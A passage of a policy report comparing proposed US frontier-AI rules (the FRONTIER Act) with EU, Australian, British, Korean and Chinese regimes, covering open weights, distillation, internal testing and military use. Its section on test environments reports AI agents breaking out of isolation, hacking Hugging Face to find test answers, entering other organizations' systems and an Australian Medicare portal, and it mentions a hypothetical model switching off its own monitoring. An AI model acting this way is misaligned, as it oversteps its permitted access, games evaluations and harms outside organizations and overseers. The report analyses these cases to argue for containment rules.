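- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply with certain goods and technology without a license.
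- Commerce also circulated draft rules based on its powers over technology supply chains.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese labs.

Officials who feared that restrictions would stifle innovation blocked all four proposals. In July, a source told Axios that the government was now taking a slower approach that included procurement rules and the threat of Entity List restrictions.

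These measures would affect different people. An Entity List restriction would make it harder for a lab to buy American technology, but would not by itself prohibit an American from downloading a model the lab had already published. A procurement ban would keep a model out of federal agencies and perhaps their contractors. Hosting conditions would affect more users, because most businesses rent access to large open models instead of buying the machines to run them.

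Hosting conditions are the most useful of these for safety, if they depend on testing rather than nationality. A cloud company could offer a powerful open model only after an evaluator had tested it, and would have to block uses that the tests showed to be dangerous. This would restore some of the monitoring that is lost when a developer publishes weights. The proposal the White House considered was cruder because unlimited liability might lead cloud companies to drop every Chinese model, including harmless ones.

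Controls on chips work earlier, by making large models harder to train. At the H100 speed used above for the compute threshold, performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. A lab would struggle to smuggle that many, but it could rent them in another country, so controls on cloud computing matter too. China has limited capacity to make its own chips, and Amodei argues in the Anthropic post that China therefore cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

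Chip controls have limited use in preventing a particular harm. They slow the training of new models but do not affect weights that are already public, and more efficient training reduces the number of chips a lab needs. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that China's open-weight developers had prioritized models that use computing power efficiently.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a lab benefit from another company's training run without stealing its weights. The lab sends many prompts to the stronger model, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes far less computing power than developing the same skills from scratch. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. He does not estimate how much longer the gap would be without it.

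AI companies usually prohibit such copying in their terms of service, but they have trouble stopping it. According to PPC Land, the operators use large numbers of fake accounts, which Anthropic often identifies only after they have collected a lot of material. A lawsuit for breach of contract would face the same obstacles abroad as a federal fine.

The FRONTIER Act gives the government little help in detecting distillation. It treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident, but not ordinary answers to paying customers, even if a rival collects millions of them. Congress could require large developers to report industrial-scale distillation and allow them to share information about suspicious accounts with each other. It could also direct the Commerce Department to consider such distillation when deciding on Entity List restrictions.

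Any rule against unauthorized distillation would have to distinguish it from ordinary uses of the technique. Developers distill their own large models to make cheaper ones, and some companies allow customers to do the same. A rule based on the owner's permission would allow both uses, but a general ban on training with another model's outputs would prohibit them.

### The industry letter and Amodei's answer

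Seventy-seven companies and other organizations published a letter defending open models on 24 July 2026. The signatories included Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. As PPC Land summarizes it, the letter argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train them, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It asks the government to pay for shared computing and data, and to avoid early restrictions that could drive development overseas.

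Open models give users a kind of security that closed ones cannot. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can also rely on a model that its provider cannot change or shut down. The June order against Anthropic showed why this matters, because customers around the world lost access to two closed models within hours.

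Openness also helps people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal, which farmers in East Africa can use to diagnose cassava disease. Models like these are far below any threshold in the federal plans.

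The letter makes a stronger claim about safety. Its signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Many signatories would also profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

Amodei answered three days later in a post from Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the outcome. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, or about a model that an authoritarian government trained in secret for its army.

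Amodei proposed three measures instead: strict controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense would take several years even in the best case.

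The evidence from cybersecurity partly supports each side. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, but it was a closed model, and they had access only because Anthropic selected them. An open model would also have helped the many software teams that Anthropic did not select, but it would have helped attackers too. In biology Amodei has the better argument, because a company can distribute a software patch in a day, while vaccinating a country takes much longer. This is a reason to judge open models by what they can do, and to be strictest about biological capabilities.

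Amodei's testing proposal has the same weakness as the FRONTIER Act, since Congress cannot make a lab in Beijing submit a model before release. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, because it has as much to fear from biological weapons as anyone. Without an agreement, strict tests for American open models could lead users to switch to Chinese ones. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model is already about three months ahead of the best American one.

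The government can test public weights without a foreign lab's permission. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. Congress could fund CAISI to test every powerful open model within days of its release, warn the companies that need to fix their software, and decide which models American cloud services may host. These measures would not recall a dangerous model, but they would give defenders a better chance of acting before attackers learned to use it.

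## Internal use, testing and government use

A rule that takes effect when a developer releases a model does not cover the months the model may spend inside the company beforehand. During that time, someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act outside its test environment. Helen Toner raised the first two dangers with Axios in June, and the third became public a month later.

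An unreleased model can be riskier than the version customers later get, because staff often run it without the usual safeguards to find out what it can do. The best reason to focus rules on release is that far fewer people have access to a model before then. Limited access reduces misuse by the public, but a model can be stolen or escape even if only one copy exists.

### Agents that left their test environments

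In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack. The company had turned off some safeguards because they would have hidden the models' full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of an environment designed to be highly isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They were looking for the answers to the test and found them in Hugging Face's database. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it "a significant security incident".

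The facts came out in stages. Hugging Face reported in mid-July that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added that it had never meant to release the prototype and that its models had also entered a few accounts on other services. A fuller report in August revealed that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

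After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had compromised systems at three organizations, as *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported. One of the models was a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Two of the organizations had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). By 10 September Anthropic had found a fourth case (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

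Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the environment for the first three cases. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. The models then attacked real systems as if these were part of the exercise.

CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* counts six test runs in those three cases, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. Labs run so many tests that even rare failures add up. If isolation failed in one run in 10,000, 141,000 runs would produce about 14 failures. The earliest of the six runs took place in April, about three months before Anthropic began its review. A reporting deadline would not have helped during those months, because it starts only when the developer learns of an incident.

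Some dispute the description of these events as AI "going rogue". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Anthropic also said that its models had not deliberately tried to escape, and mainly blamed the configuration mistake. That explanation fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's, where the models got past an existing barrier. But regulators don't need to settle what the models were "trying" to do before writing a rule about test environments, because outsiders' systems need protection from a badly configured test as much as from a model that resists control.

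### What the plans cover before release

Under the FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives, safety frameworks, IVO assessments and emergency orders apply to internal use, and a company can have duties even if it never releases a model.

The transparency report, by contrast, is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, which the bill defines as making the model available to a third party. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Without this exclusion, a lab would have to publish the report before an outside tester could help find out what belonged in it.

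The exclusion still leaves two gaps. The public would never get a transparency report on a model like OpenAI's prototype, however capable it was. A lab could also give a new model to several hundred companies as a "research preview", collect their comments, and argue that evaluation was the primary purpose. Congress could close the second gap by limiting the exclusion to testers who do not use the model in their own business.

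Every three months, large developers must send the government a summary of risks from "internal use", which the bill does not define. The section on emergency orders lists "development, deployment, or internal use" as separate activities, so a lab could argue that a safety test is part of development and leave it out of the summary. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all happened during tests. Defining internal use to include training and testing would close this loophole.

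| Stage | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Emergency order possible | Security program covers the whole development environment |
| Use by the company's own staff | Framework and quarterly summaries for large developers; IVO for the very largest | Included in the six-monthly risk report if the model is substantially riskier than those on offer |
| Access for outside testers | No transparency report | Testers must meet security standards |
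| Release to selected customers | Transparency report, which the developer may delay for security reasons | No system card |
| General release | Transparency report | System card, if the model is materially more capable or less protected |

Anthropic would let the developer judge whether an internal model is "substantially riskier" than its products and so belongs in the public risk report. The developer could reasonably leave out a prototype that is only slightly better at hacking than its latest product, even if staff run the prototype without safeguards. Congress could require developers to compare the models as people use them, so that a model without safeguards would count as riskier than the same model with them.

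In other respects, Anthropic's framework is well suited to dangers inside a lab. One of its four listed risks is automated AI research, which would mostly take place before any release. Outside evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, and the security program would have to protect against insiders as well as outside attackers. It is less clear whether an agency could restrict a model that only staff use. The power to restrict models applies to those a developer has "deployed", and the framework also applies that word to internal use, so an agency could argue that such a model is covered.

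### Containment rules and regular assessments

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to add explicit rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 24 August that he was pushing for a committee vote in September. In Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, he said the bill already assumes that a lot of work will go into containment.

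The current text only partly supports that. The security measures in a framework mainly guard against theft, and the list of required contents includes nothing specifically about containing a model.

The incidents suggest that the new language should require checks that test machines are offline, as well as live monitoring that can halt a test as soon as a model contacts an outside system. Such a check would have kept Anthropic's models from reaching the three organizations, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which found a way around the isolation. Live monitoring could have limited the damage in both cases. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and strengthened its test environments, so requiring such monitoring looks practical.

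Congress could require frameworks to cover containment and leave the detailed technical settings to the Under Secretary, who must review the minimum requirements every year. Settings written into a statute would soon be out of date. Only large developers are required to have a framework, but a smaller lab with a frontier model can also test it for dangerous skills. The containment duty should therefore apply to every frontier developer and to outside companies that run tests for them.

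The bill also does not require developers to tell the victims. A developer would report an incident to the government, but the two organizations that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems would have had no right under the bill to be told. Congress could require the developer to notify, within the same 72 hours, any organization whose systems its model has entered. Ian Reynolds, who manages public policy at Hugging Face, has asked for better standardized disclosure of such incidents.

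Toner's proposal to assess each company's most capable models every quarter would address more dangers than containment rules would. If a new model is equally likely to appear at any time, its first quarterly assessment would come about six weeks later on average. The average wait would be about three months under the FRONTIER Act, which requires an IVO report at least every six months. The bill also requires quarterly summaries, but the company writes those itself.

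Even a quarterly assessment could miss the problem Anthropic found. An assessor who measured only what the models could do would have learned that they were good at hacking, which Anthropic already knew. The assessor would have had to examine the test logs or the network to find the April incident. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. That assessment should include the developer's test environments.

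Lawsuits may add to the pressure on labs. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

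The suit relies on California's computer-access law, which covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission. Lawmakers wrote it with human hackers in mind, so a court may have to decide whether a company knowingly did what its model did during a test. At a Senate hearing the next day, Josh Hawley proposed a simpler principle: "if you break it, you pay for it." A rule like that would not require proof of what the company knew, and it would give labs a reason to contain their tests even where no regulator had told them how. The FRONTIER Act would not stop states from taking either approach, as long as the law applied generally and did not single out AI developers.

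### The European research exemption

The European Union's AI Act already regulates the most capable models, and the European Commission enforces those rules. The act's exemption for research may cover incidents like these, though there are arguments on both sides.

Article 2 of the act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Another paragraph exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell has the strongest case for the exemption, because it was never on the market.

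The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on sale when the tests took place. The exemption's wording covers only testing before a model reaches the market. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. A company could reply that a test version with weaker safeguards is a separate, unreleased model, but that reply is weak if the two versions share almost all of their training.

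The Commission might also use an exception in Article 2, under which the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, because the break-in involved Hugging Face's real servers. But an accidental break-in is a poor fit for the act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules.

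The research exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without the paperwork required for a commercial product. That makes sense for a university group with a small model, but less sense for a test that is dangerous because the model is very capable and its safeguards are off. The FRONTIER Act avoids this uncertainty because it has no general research exemption.

### Government and military use

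The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A developer that sells to the Pentagon still has all its other duties, but its framework need not address those risks, an IVO need not assess them, and the Secretary of Commerce cannot base an emergency order on them.

The bill gives no reasons for the exclusion, but some are easy to see. Armed forces sometimes cause great harm lawfully and on purpose. A cyberattack on an enemy's power grid could easily do more than $1 billion in damage, and without the exclusion a developer might have to treat a successful mission as a catastrophe to prevent. Private assessors may also lack the security clearances to examine military uses, and few presidents would want the Commerce Department to be able to halt a military operation.

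The wording probably comes from California's SB 53, which has the same exclusion. The exclusion made sense in a state law because states have very little power to regulate the federal government, but Congress can regulate federal agencies and so has less reason to copy it. Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which would bring the exclusion into Anthropic's plan too.

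The exclusion is broader than these reasons require. It covers every federal agency, including those that do no fighting or spying, and it seems to cover accidents as well as intended harm. Suppose the Air Force lawfully uses a model to disable an enemy's radar, and the model goes on to shut down hospitals in a neutral country. Nobody intended the shutdowns, but the risk came from a lawful operation, so the developer could argue that its framework did not have to address it.

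A loss of control would still be reportable, because that part of the incident definition does not depend on catastrophic risk. But if it happens on a classified network, the developer may not be able to see it and so could not report it.

The bill also lets a developer delay the transparency report for a confidential release until it first deploys the model without confidentiality obligations, which may never happen with a military model. The Under Secretary would still know that the model exists, but could not inspect how the military uses it.

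Military use of AI is already widespread. Nextgov, which published Kelley's article, put GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, at almost 1.7 million users in July. Much of that use is probably office work, and secrecy and the needs of combat are poor reasons to exempt office work from the ordinary rules.

The government might also train a frontier model itself. The bill applies to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and it is unclear whether that includes a federal agency. Even if it does, the fines might not apply. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to make a federal agency pay certain civil fines because Congress had not clearly agreed to them.

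Congress could narrow the exclusion to harm that officials lawfully intend in military, intelligence or law enforcement operations. Accidents and loss of control would then count as catastrophic risks wherever they happened. Government evaluators with security clearances could assess classified uses and report to the congressional committees that already oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies. These changes would not give the Commerce Department control over military operations. An emergency order can apply to particular users or purposes, so the Secretary could suspend public access to a model without cutting off the military.

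### Businesses that build on covered models

Most people will encounter a frontier model through another company's product. A bank might build an agent on a covered model to handle customers' complaints, and a hospital might use one to schedule operations. The FRONTIER Act places no duties on a business that only deploys a model this way, and it leaves states free to regulate such businesses through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law.

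There is a reasonable argument for this division. A banking agent and a hospital agent pose very different dangers, and states already regulate much of what banks, hospitals and landlords do. A federal office with a handful of specialists could supervise five or ten labs, but not hundreds of thousands of businesses. States can also try different rules and copy the ones that work.

The argument's weakness is that a business can make a model more dangerous by connecting it to other systems. An agent with access to a company's payments or machinery can do harm that the same model could not do in a chat window. Anthropic's incidents are a warning to these businesses too, because the models' instructions had described their surroundings incorrectly. A business that tells its agent not to touch the payroll system, but still gives it access, is relying on the instruction alone. State law can make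 that business pay for the damage, but if it does not understand the model, it may not know which precautions to take.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk to anyone, including the businesses that buy their models. A state could fine a bank for a badly designed agent, but could not require the model's developer to warn the bank about a dangerous capability. The federal transparency report would provide some of this information, though the developer could redact it. Congress could require developers to give business customers the safety information they need to build an agent, under a confidentiality agreement where necessary.

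Some businesses might escape both federal and state rules. In its limits on state law, the bill defines a developer as anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, with no minimum size. A company that fine-tunes a small model for its own agent has trained a model, so it is no longer "solely a deployer". States therefore could not require it to report safety incidents under a law aimed at AI developers, and the federal reporting duty would not apply because the model is far below the compute threshold.

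Congress could fix this by displacing state law only for developers that have federal duties on the same subject. Trahan's November revision would go further and leave stronger state laws in force.

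## How plans in other countries compare

The European Union already has powers over frontier models that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers under the AI Act. Australia has announced a similar law, and the British government has decided against one. South Korea and China have quite different laws in force.

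### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. Because the act has no revenue or spending test, it would cover two of the hypothetical companies that the House bills mostly miss, the lab without revenue and the rich firm with an efficient model.

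The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It can also raise or lower the threshold. Daniel King proposed similar changes to the FRONTIER Act. The Commission's guidelines also settle the fine-tuning question that the American bill leaves open. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as a new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute, so the small firm that added half a percent would have no duties.

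Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. It allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

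The European rules cover a wider range of harms than the American plans. CSIS notes that they add large-scale manipulation and violations of rights to the usual list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The longer list covers dangers that a threshold of 50 deaths leaves out, but it also makes compliance harder to judge. Researchers disagree about how to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, and they agree even less on how to test whether it manipulates a population.

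The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict sales of a model or have the model withdrawn from the European market. None of these steps requires an imminent catastrophe, so the Commission can act on serious but slow-moving dangers, as a regulator could under Trahan's proposed corrective orders. The largest fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a lab with no sales could be fined up to €15 million.

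The Commission has yet to fine anyone under these powers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke out of test environments. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. So far the Commission has only requested information, asking whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU.

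Besides the dispute over the act's research exemption, the Commission has a timing problem. The Hugging Face breach and the first three Anthropic cases all happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began, so the companies could argue that it cannot punish earlier conduct. A failure to improve their risk assessments after that date would be easier to prove.

### Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a public portal for Australian Medicare statistics and took information without authorization. OpenAI told the government in September. The direct harm was minor, and according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

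Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator on 10 November. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls during development and after release, manage serious risks, and rapidly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. That wording would cover the hypothetical model that switched off its own monitoring, a case the FRONTIER Act might miss.

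Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could also penalize a company that refuses independent checks of its models. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has given no amounts.

The duties will be part of Australia's national AI standards, which began as a plan for data centers. The Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* describes a single framework for large data centers and AI training, with requirements on energy, water and safety. The government expects to legislate early in 2027.

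The EU and South Korea already have binding rules for frontier developers, although Albanese called Australia a "first mover". Australia's proposed criminal offense of failure to prevent harm is more original. It is one of 18 recommendations from an official review that the government has accepted. A company would commit the offense if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia already has a similar offense for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. The proposed offense would avoid the question of what a company "knew" about its model's conduct, which may decide the California lawsuit against OpenAI.

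The plan has two gaps. According to ABC News, the government's definition of frontier AI covers only the most advanced models at any given time, so a company slightly behind the leaders cannot tell whether the plan applies to it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing and how the public would know they were competent. An institute that cannot recruit competent testers would have to rely on the developers' own tests.

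### The United Kingdom

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, but no such law exists. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release.

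According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), Reynolds's main argument is that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute (AISI) could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but it can test models before release only because developers agree to it.

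The fear has some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their models in the EU despite its binding rules. Voluntary access is not secure either, since the American export directive of June cut off allied governments regardless of what their own laws required. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, the minister said that Britain had spent weeks working with the labs and the US government to retain AISI's access (Narayan, 2026).

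According to Constantin, Reynolds also argued that a country with AI rules but no companies to apply them to is no better off than one with many companies and no rules. This argument understates Britain's position, because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. A British court could enforce orders against its offices and staff much more easily than against those of a lab in California or Beijing.

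The strongest criticism comes from Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risks
- no legal right of access to models
- no independent verification of safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and internal use
- no required evidence of safety before release
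- no mandatory incident reporting
- no power to stop a model
- weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
- inadequate liability and redress
- weak protection for whistleblowers

The FRONTIER Act at least partly addresses most of these, but does little about liability, whistleblowers or open weights. The committee also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In September another parliamentary committee had called for a body to oversee the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

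The government relies on expertise instead. In the October speech, Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. Earlier laws protecting child workers had failed because the state could not enforce them. The comparison also supports the committee's position, because the 1833 act gave inspectors a legal right to enter a mill, while AISI has no legal right to examine a model.

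### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet tests of technical sophistication and risk. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act covers conduct abroad that affects South Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the South Korean law therefore gives officials someone to serve with an order.

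The ministry can investigate a violation and order the company to stop or correct it. But the largest fine for disobeying is 30 million won, about $20,000, which Anthropic earns in about ten seconds. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The fine alone gives a lab almost no reason to obey, though it may still do so because it wants South Korean customers or government contracts.

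Civil society groups object instead that many of the act's protections are for "users", meaning the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI. The patients and borrowers affected by the results have few rights under it.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies even more on cooperation. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the act does not provide for fines.

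China regulates AI services offered to the public rather than powerful models. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering it to people in China. No compute threshold applies, so even a weak chatbot can need approval. The measures do not cover research or services that are not offered to the Chinese public, so most internal use is exempt.

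A Chinese technical standard requires at least 90 percent of a sample of a model's answers to be acceptable, and requires the model to refuse at least 95 percent of questions sampled from a forbidden list. The American plans set no comparable pass marks. China can set them because much of what it tests for is prohibited content, including political content, and testers can count the bad answers. They cannot measure the probability of a pandemic by counting answers. China's voluntary safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but the filing system includes little testing for them.

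Chinese regulators can order a service to correct a problem or suspend it, and can have foreign services blocked. The fine depends on which other law the company broke. The Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), while a serious violation of the privacy law can cost 5 percent of yearly revenue.

### The main differences

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces | Largest penalty | Main gap or criticism |
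|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | May not reach tests before release |
| Australia: law planned for early 2027 | Frontier companies operating in Australia | Security, risk management, independent checks, incident reports | New regulator | Not yet announced | Vague definition; too few skilled testers |
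| UK: frontier law rejected in December 2026 | No company by law | None; voluntary testing by AISI | Nobody | None | Ten gaps listed by a Commons committee |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Models of at least 10^26 operations that meet further tests | Risk assessment and reduction, incident handling | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Tiny fines; few rights for people affected by AI |
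| China: generative AI measures, in force since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in China | Security assessment and filing, content controls | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Suspension; fines under other laws | Little testing for catastrophic risks; internal use excluded |

The EU differs from the American bills most in who can punish a company. The Commission can investigate a developer, order a change and impose a fine itself, and the company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would know most about a violation, but a state or federal attorney general would have to sue. The European process is faster and keeps the technical experts in charge of the case. However, the Commission both brings the case and decides it until a court reviews the decision, which is a serious drawback if officials have a political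 reason to dislike the company.

The plans also differ in how they deal with a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. The EU can cover such a model by designating it individually. South Korea, and the United States under the FRONTIER Act, would have to change their thresholds. China's rules would cover the model only if someone offered it to the public. Since the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, the power to designate models will probably matter more each year than whether the threshold starts at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

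### What a country without a leading lab can enforce

A country can bar a company from selling there even if the company has no office in the country. The threat is stronger when the market is larger. If a lab earned $68 billion a year and its sales matched each economy's share of world output, it would earn about $12 billion in the EU (roughly 18 percent of output), $2.3 billion in Britain (3.4 percent) and $1.1 billion in Australia (1.6 percent).

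A fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue would be $2 billion. That is about two months of the lab's European sales, but almost two years of its Australian sales. The lab might leave Australia rather than pay. It would lose customers and help its rivals by leaving, so Australia still has some power, but probably not enough to change how the lab trains models everywhere. Australia could more credibly require reports and local safeguards that cost a few million dollars a year.

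Small countries can make it cheaper for companies to comply with their rules by accepting documents that the companies already write for other governments. If Britain and Australia both accepted the EU's safety reports and incident forms, a developer would gain little by avoiding either market. The two governments could then spend their money on checking the reports.

A long test before release would be harder to impose. If Australia required a 90-day test, a lab could release its model elsewhere first and in Australia three months later. The delay would mostly hurt Australian businesses, while people in other countries could still use the model to attack Australian systems.

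Exclusion from the market has another weakness, which the Medicare breach illustrates. An agent can enter an Australian server whether or not its developer sells anything in Australia. Driving a company out would remove the government's main leverage over it and leave the danger in place. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, the official review of the breach, recommends instead that the government encourage frontier firms to do research, training and safety work in Australia, to maximize its leverage over them. A company with a large data center in the country has property that a court can seize and permits it must renew. However, a government competing for that data center may be tempted to be lenient with its owner.

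Procurement requires no new powers over foreign companies, because a government can refuse to buy a model unless the developer agrees to outside tests and prompt incident reports. Public agencies have bargaining power as large customers, but it declines as they come to depend on the product. Narayan told Parliament that two British pilot programs had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government code. A government that relies on such a tool for its own security will hesitate to cancel the contract. The contract should also cover incidents involving any of the developer's models, because an agent that breaks into a public system may run on a different model from the one the government bought.

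Rules for businesses that deploy models are the easiest to enforce because those businesses, such as banks, hospitals and power companies, are inside the country. Such rules also work for Chinese open-weight models whose developers ignore foreign courts. A bank regulator could forbid banks from using a model in payments unless an independent tester had examined it. Britain may move toward such rules through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water. Narayan said the government was considering how operators could identify and report near misses involving AI.

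Civil liability can also reach a foreign developer through a local business. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product from outside the EU injures someone, the victim can normally claim against the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. An importer that may have to pay has a reason to ask the developer for evidence of safety.

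But rules on deployment protect a country only from the models its own businesses use. They would not have stopped OpenAI's agent from entering the Medicare portal, and they do not bind a criminal abroad who has downloaded an open-weight model. For protection from those dangers, a country without a leading lab depends mostly on its own cyber defenses and on the rules that the United States and China apply to their developers.

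## Whether a partial plan is a good start

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act back it as a base for later laws, and few call it complete. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private verifiers, calls the bill "the starting point" for closing the gap between what models can do and people's ability to control them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "a very promising first step" in a collection of praise from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

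Critics reply that a partial law may never be followed by a stronger one, particularly if it stops states from passing stronger laws themselves. Much of the disagreement is therefore about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. States can set stricter rules if the federal law is a "floor", but not if it is a "ceiling".

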